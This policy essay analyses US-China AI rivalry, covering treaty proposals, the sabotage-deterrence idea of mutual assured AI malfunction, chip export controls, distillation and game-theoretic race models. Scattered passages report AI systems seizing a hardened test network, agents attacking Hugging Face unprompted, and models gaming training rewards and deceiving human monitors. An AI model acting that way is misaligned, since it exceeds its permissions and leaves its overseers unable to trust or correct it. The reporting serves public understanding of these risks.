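Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argued that China would probably not obey an international ban, and that a domestic one would restrict American companies while companies like DeepSeek kept developing the technology. MIRI's own figures support the second point. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Sanders agrees that the two countries would have to cooperate, and replied that Ronald Reagan, a conservative, had negotiated a nuclear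 treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang doubted that a treaty could survive cheating. They wrote that armed forces want the abilities that a halt would forbid, such as hacking. Without a way to verify compliance, each government would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

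MIRI replies that the treaty would not depend on trust. Because so few factories make the necessary chips, governments could track new chips, find old ones and inspect how their owners use them. Each country would also rely on its own intelligence services. Violators would face sanctions and then, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. If the inspections work, this answers the charge that the treaty has no means of enforcement. But sanctions would have much less effect on the United States or China than on a small country, and either could use its veto to obstruct the technical staff.

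The draft may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. They wrote this before Mythos and OpenAI's Astra models took over AISI's hardened test network. According to Reason, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. A cap on new training would not affect models that developers have already built.

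Both governments would also have to accept a loss. Scher and colleagues say that the United States would lose its technological lead under the agreement. China might instead fear that the United States would keep its lead, because American companies could keep running the better models they had at signing. MIRI admits that the political will is missing and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The SI Dialogue could become such a measure, though neither government has presented it as a step towards a cap.

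### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that fear could restrain the two countries without a treaty. Suppose one of them starts a project to hand AI research over entirely to AI. Even if this made research only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of progress into a year. If the project's managers lost control of it, every country would be in danger. If they kept control, their government might be able to dominate all the others. Either way, the rival has a reason to disable the project, and a government that expects this has less reason to start the project.

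They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks they describe escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Hackers or insiders could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, the attacker could openly shut down a data centre's cooling or power, or bomb it as a last resort. Defending against these attacks would be very hard. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and its staff could still sabotage it.

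Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires a rival to act before a project succeeds, so the rival has to know about the project in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to learn most of this by spying. They also want inspections, and the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to accept them. They suggest that AI systems might one day examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer complied, so that no foreign inspector would see its secrets.

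The threat must also be credible. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments to develop more ways of disrupting AI projects by cyberattack, and to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as Washington and Moscow limited missile defences in 1972. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether governments would develop these methods quickly enough, and whether leaders would use them. Bombing a data centre would be a drastic step for two countries at peace.

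Finally, both governments need to know which activities would provoke an attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, such a red line must be clear, and the other side must be able to monitor it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most concerned about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from today's research by people with AI assistance. But developers may hand the work over to AI gradually, as METR's estimate suggests, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether people still direct the research inside. Trump and Xi have not even defined the "minimal safeguards" that Trump says they both want, so they are a long way from agreeing on a red line.

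### Could sabotage start a war?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. According to the paper, deterrence is also unlikely to do more than slow AI progress.

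As safeguards, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, so that the other side would not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities. They think cyberattacks would usually be enough, and compare them to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet did not start a war, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

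Even after clear warnings, a government may be unable to tell secret sabotage from an ordinary failure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs are unpredictable, which would help an attacker hide. If a government never discovers an attack, it learns nothing from the attack about the risk of continuing. But once it expects sabotage, it may blame a rival for an ordinary failure, which would make the outcome Xiao Qian fears, retaliation for a malfunction, more likely.

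Supporters of deterrence can reply that an unrestrained race might also end in war, since a government that saw its rival about to gain permanent dominance might attack even if it had no doctrine of doing so. That risk is a good reason for the two governments to discuss in advance what would alarm them, but a weaker reason to rely on sabotage for long, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not recommend. They expect the standoff to be temporary and to push governments towards inspections.

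### Britain's plan for the G20

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants other countries to have a say. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026)). He presented Britain as an honest broker. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into effect (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). In the same speech he announced an AI partnership with the United States, which may make Beijing doubt his neutrality.

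On 30 November Burnham gave Parliament four principles for the pact: human control of AI, openness about what laboratories discover, independent checks on how developers manage risk, and the greatest benefit from the technology. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposal the "Manchester Compact", after the city that will host the summit in November 2027, and says it would also include incident reporting.

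Washington would have to let outsiders check the American companies that build most of the leading models. Beijing would have to accept the same checks on Chinese developers and work through the G20, although it prefers the UN and has founded its own AI organisation. According to the Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, Britain would first seek technical standards that companies could largely supervise themselves, and leave a formal agreement on regulation until later because the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

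Trump has already rejected the second step. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, he spoke against "globalist regulation" and said "we won't allow that to happen", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. CNA reported that he also told Fox News that week that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. Trump therefore seems more open to an arrangement with Xi than to a global one.

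Britain and other middle powers have little leverage to change Trump's mind. Some supply things that AI needs, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory, but American export rules already cover many of these products. On 15 November Britain, Japan, South Korea and six other countries signed a declaration with the United States on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, so they could hardly threaten to withhold supplies from Washington soon afterwards. The comparison with 2008 does not help much either, because the financial crisis had already hurt most of the governments involved by then.

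Burnham's supporters can point to AISI, which has expertise that other governments lack. Technical standards might also spread without a treaty if the main developers adopted them. But Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, told Politico that full standards would take years to develop. Burnham said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. Yet officials expect no separate session on AI when he takes over the presidency in Miami this month, and detailed talks will start only in 2027. His government also wants an international agreement before it introduces a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it has no such law to offer as a model.

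None of Burnham's four principles limits how powerful a model may become. OpenAI or DeepSeek could report every incident, admit independent inspectors and still train a larger model each year.

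## Do chip controls hold China back?

DeepSeek can train a larger model each year only if it can get the compute. Supporters of chip controls say the controls limit its compute, while critics say their main effect is to send customers to Huawei. Both could be right. Controls might reduce China's compute without making its models much weaker, and they might speed up China's own chip industry whether or not its models get weaker, so each effect needs separate evidence.

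### How much compute each country has

Researchers compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer instead estimated how much compute China's AI services need and got almost the same number. This is weak confirmation, because the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork and its author had already seen the first.

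By then, the leading chip designers had produced about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Applying those shares to the 20 million gives roughly 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China. ChinaTalk's figure for China is higher partly because it includes chips rented in other countries.

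China has places to put more chips. It has about 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, and companies are building or have announced another 50 in China, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). New sites in Inner Mongolia have cheap electricity and take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 months in the United States, but they don't have enough good processors.

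Huawei cannot supply the chips that China's AI companies need. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. In testimony to Congress in June, Feith cited an IFP estimate of only 1 to 2 per cent. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* in the Hindustan Times.

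Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weak chips by linking several times as many of them, because it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that China makes too few AI chips for this, and that rival companies would have to pool the ones they have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, built with Ascend chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

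American controls reduce China's compute, but since January 2026 Beijing has also caused part of the shortage. IFP (2026) estimated that that month's US export rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, which would have given Chinese developers about four times as much compute as China could manufacture that year. Beijing let in only a fraction of them.

### Subsidiaries, rented chips and diversion

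Chinese companies have also obtained American chips outside China. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new section that covered the whole world. So when BIS shelved the rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS took a year to clarify the licence requirement publicly. On 31 May 2026, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement had applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries all along, wherever they were. By then, those subsidiaries might have acquired hundreds of thousands of chips, according to a supply-chain source who spoke to Reuters, cited in *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026). No official count has confirmed this. Nvidia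 said it already knew about the requirement from a Commerce Department letter. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had.

It also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which still appeared to be legal (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

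IFP forecast how much this would matter if Washington did nothing. It counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, as ChinaTalk had done, and then projected each source forward. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the main results:

| Compute available to China (H100-equivalents) | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
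| Rented abroad | 1 million | 2.8 million |

Rented chips would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and more than two-fifths of the growth until then. IFP expected smuggling to supply another 7 per cent. About 65 per cent of the total would come from US-designed chips.

Estimates of smuggling vary most, because the people involved hide it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started with indictments and press investigations, which pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected cases, its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's compute at the time, and its upper limit was 1.6 million. Hindustan Times, also citing IFP, puts smuggled chips at a fifth of China's current supply. That is hard to reconcile with 7 per cent a year later unless the two figures count different things, since chips already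 smuggled in would remain in China. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The November 2026 rule on remote access was meant to prevent the growth in rentals that IFP had forecast. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters. By the end of 2028, China would reach a given level of training compute a little over a month later for every 10 per cent of this rented compute that the rule stops. If the rule stopped half, the delay would be five or six months. How much it will stop depends on how many licences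 BIS grants and how broadly it interprets the exemption for recommender systems. BIS has already refused to act on applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, which would have roughly doubled the rented supply.

Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that it would slow the training of the company's models. The start-up Moonshot AI, which now releases a major model about every six months, might need more than a year to release one if it lost all its overseas compute, a person familiar with the company told Reuters (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, is also late, but the rule is unlikely to be the original cause, because Z.ai had planned to release the model in November and the rule took effect only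 on the 19th.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are closer to American ones in capability than the difference in compute would suggest. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. American models have led it since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

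CAISI also found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed this, citing an independent index on which the gap had stayed about the same. It also suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI is part of the department that administers the chip controls, but its estimate of an eight-month gap is close to Epoch AI's average, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the gap is widening.

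The size of the gap also depends on the task. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a ranking based on which answers users prefer. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the top American models in mathematics. But according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), a joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was well behind the newest American models in cyber abilities. For governments worried about hacking, the cyber result matters more than users' preferences.

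Trump said in September that China was at least a year behind the United States in AI. Published tests of released models show a smaller gap. His figure might be right for unreleased models, but outsiders cannot test those from either country.

Chip controls might put China further behind. The blogger scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that "months behind" usually means how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. How long China will need to reach today's American level depends on how much compute it can get in the meantime. A country seven months behind by the usual measure could need a year to reach that level if its chip supply shrank. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap might grow to nine months.

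### How a follower keeps up

Chinese developers make up some of the difference through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer pays for the queries and a relatively small amount of training, but avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model required.

Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission. According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba alone of more than 151 million exchanges in three months. China has rejected such accusations, and Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's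 improvement to changes in the model's design.

IFP has tried to measure how much distillation helps. It estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, and that this should put American models about 13 months ahead. The actual gap was about 6.5 months, and IFP credited distillation with closing the other half. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures are consistent if each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time:

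16 = 2⁴, so 13 months ÷ 4 doublings = 3.25 months per doubling

6.5 months ÷ 3.25 = 2 doublings, or 4 times the compute

On this estimate, China would have to double its compute relative to the United States just to gain about three months. By the same arithmetic, new controls that cut China's training compute by a third would extend the American lead by only about two months.

Distillation may not account for all of the 6.5 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies. But it attributes the difference to "drafting" behind those companies, which includes distillation but also reading published research, buying the same training materials more cheaply, and copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. *Distillation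 Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a start, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check, which takes compute. Beren, whose own company distils models, also thinks that Chinese experts could write equally good training data, though at a higher cost.

Open publication helps followers even when nobody breaks a rule. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. Several other developers soon released similar models after OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. A follower that already knows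 an approach works can avoid using compute to test approaches that fail.

A developer cannot overtake the leader by copying alone, though it might if the copied models became good enough to speed up its own research. CNAS (2026) noted that the Chinese company MiniMax has said one of its models helped to train itself. Copying also does not provide the chips needed to serve users. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Benchmarks measure how well one copy of a model performs, so they do not show how a chip shortage limits the number of copies a country can run. That number matters for both the economy and large-scale cyberattacks.

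The evidence so far suggests that having less compute sets Chinese models back by months rather than years. Anthropic argues that stopping both distillation and evasion of the chip controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower figure is close to the estimates by IFP and ChinaTalk, but the upper one is well above them. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

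### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Both supporters and critics of the controls point to China's low orders for the H200. Critics see them as proof that the United States has lost a market it used to dominate. Brookings' *Ball game's over* notes that Huawei recovered from an earlier American ban and went on to make consumer products with advanced chips that could compete with American ones. On this view, Beijing learned from the restrictions that it could not rely on American suppliers, and the offer of H200s came too late to change its mind.

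Supporters of controls answer that Chinese companies wanted the chips but Beijing turned them down. The companies tried to order far more H200s than officials would let in, and they also bought weaker Nvidia graphics cards. The low orders are therefore poor evidence that Huawei's chips are good enough. They are better evidence against Lutnick's plan to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, since Beijing can block that plan.

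Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance in chips before the controls, but they probably strengthened the policy. The state's Big Fund for chipmaking dates from 2014, eight years before Washington restricted AI chips. Data centres that use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's can now get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, has said that because of the November rule the company will increasingly train its models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

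IFP argues that even at its peak Huawei's production will fall well short of Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's compute without taking sales from Huawei. If so, withholding H200s does little to raise Huawei's output now, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet the extra demand. It may still raise Huawei's prices and give engineers more reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) described the disadvantage to China, whose companies have to choose between building better models soon and becoming more resistant to sanctions later.

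A ban on selling finished processors to China gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but controls on memory and on chipmaking equipment such as lithography machines make it harder for them to supply that market. Critics of chip controls often overlook this difference. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. For now, the limits on production matter more than the protected market. But Huawei has said that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

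### What would settle the argument

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips there after 2022. DeepSeek, for example, became known for getting more out of fewer chips. Scarcity may have forced it to become efficient, in which case the controls had a benefit for China that no count of chips would show. Or it might have found the same methods without the controls and used them on a much larger cluster. Chinese models also owe part of their quality to American ones. Published scores combine what Chinese developers could do with their own compute, talent and data and what they derive from the United States, but *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the two.

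The next two years should provide better evidence, because Washington is restricting rented compute while American developers try to block distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that the two measures should affect different stages of development. Blocking distillation would soon slow the smaller updates that companies make by refining an existing model, while losing rented compute would delay new flagship models, which need large training runs. If updates stay on schedule but flagship models are delayed after 17 February 2027, when existing data-centre operators will need licences, the loss of rented compute is the more likely cause. If BIS enforces the rule strictly and the gap on Epoch AI's index is still about seven months in late 2028, compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe.

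CXMT's output of usable memory will be the best early sign of whether Chinese chipmakers are overcoming the controls, since Huawei needs that memory to finish its AI chips. If Huawei's output rises well above 4 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 using Chinese memory, critics will have a much stronger case that the restrictions hastened China's independence. Beijing could provide another test by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If Huawei still sold every chip it made, IFP would be right that American chips add to China's supply without displacing Chinese ones.

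## Does a lead make AI safer?

A lead of six or seven months over China would give American companies enough time to test a new model thoroughly, if they used it for that. Amodei and other supporters of chip controls argue that a developer with no rival close behind can wait. Researchers have used mathematical models to study the incentives behind that argument for more than a decade, and the events of 2026 show how some leaders behaved.

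### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

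A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect to get *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, it has to make up the gap by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so it can expect to get about *s* − Δ. Cutting corners therefore pays if:

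*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader's best choice of safety level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead (Δ) is larger than the enmity (*e*). If it chose more safety, it would tempt the follower to overtake it, and if it chose less, it would take unnecessary risks. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
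| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the first row, the follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it cuts corners, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 by letting the leader win and almost 0.4 by cutting corners.

The model supports the claim that a lead allows caution, but enmity matters just as much. The first and last rows show that doubling the lead adds no caution if enmity doubles too. Chip controls could increase both the lead and enmity, because they slow Chinese developers and Beijing resents them. The model does not show which effect is larger, because its units do not correspond to months or chips.

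The analysis also simplifies by assuming that each team sets its level of safety once and cannot react to a rival or an accident. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that safety always slows a team down, although in practice customers may prefer a model that does what they ask. Most importantly for the argument about China, the United States has more than one team. OpenAI competes with Anthropic more closely than with DeepSeek, and the gap between the two American companies is small. Under the formula, they would have little room for caution, however far behind China was, unless they cared little which of them won.

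### What later models change

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 run no risk of disaster if neither knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows neither capability has little reason to cut safety, because a small cut is unlikely to change who wins.

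Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so the better team does not always win. They called a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. Whether Washington and Beijing should reveal more about their AI models therefore depends partly on whether a few months' lead would make victory much more likely.

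A follower's hostility can also undo the benefit of a lead. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile one that is close behind may gamble on using it before it is safe.

These models mostly treat caution as a single decision, but companies can speed up or slow down at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable company gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both companies race, and if it is high enough, only restraint is stable. In between, either outcome is possible. Under restraint, the leader may run some way ahead of safety research, then pause until either the research or its rival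 catches up. Its lead makes this pause possible, but the rival may catch up first, ending the pause before the research is ready.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They modelled companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster would stop if their rivals did, but end up in a war of attrition when they cannot monitor each other well.

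There is a little evidence on how real people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The Unsafe choice also gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. Among the 338 people analysed, those who were ahead tended to choose Safe more often, while those who were behind tended to choose Unsafe.

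That only weakly supports the case for a lead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern after the data failed to support their main hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The effect applied to pairs who had both just played Safe. Players who had just chosen Unsafe did not become more careful as their lead grew, and winners had generally taken more risks than losers. There was clearer evidence that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did. Setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

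### Keeping the lead or using it

When Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", he gave its lead as a reason. "We're leading China by a lot and we're going to keep it that way," he told reporters, according to CBS News. Earlier that month he had said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*). If the winner takes everything, a leader gains little by using up its lead to improve safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that a frontrunner may be more inclined to race if it is confident it knows what it takes to build superintelligence.

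Trump was responding partly to Amodei, who had changed his advice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with governments such as China's.

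Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. But he also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and acknowledged that the size of the lead limits how far they can slow down. Slowing down conflicts with keeping the largest possible lead unless China slows down too, or chip controls add to the lead as fast as American companies use it up. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead helps his own company, Anthropic, to pull other companies towards safer practices, but he admitted that it "also accelerates the field".

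Several analysts think the United States could slow AI development and still stay ahead of China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is a much larger supply of compute, which would remain if research slowed. ChinaTalk estimated in December that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might shrink it even less, because if American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about that long for new models to learn from. These estimates suggest that fear of China is a poor reason to refuse modest safety measures.

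### What companies have done

Anthropic's handling of Mythos in April is the best evidence that a lead can let a company be more cautious. No other company was known to have a comparable model, so Anthropic could restrict Mythos to selected organisations while they repaired their software. But the advantage did not last long, and by June customers were using Mythos's successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

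OpenAI was cautious without an obvious lead. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in OpenAI's safety policy. On 18 August it said it was pausing some other work on models, four days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Alarm about the models and pressure from staff therefore explain OpenAI's decision better than a comfortable lead.

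Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). It delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 18 November reported that it had paused training some systems, according to the Russian edition of *Inc.* Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security (Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*). These delays set the companies back, so they are better evidence of concern than statements are.

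Holding back a release does not necessarily slow development. In August Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, which did better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks. But its staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company can therefore look cautious while using its best model to build the next one. Hidden progress of this kind makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

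In November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. These people said that models had learned to game the rewards used in training and that the most advanced ones gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back releases even to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

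The sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot test the models. But the people closest to the most advanced models would be the first to notice if companies were using their lead to make AI safe, and many of them were worried. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). Fear of such competitors can justify going faster whether a company is ahead or behind.

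### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written that fear into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

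Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without adequate protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it believed that it was in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

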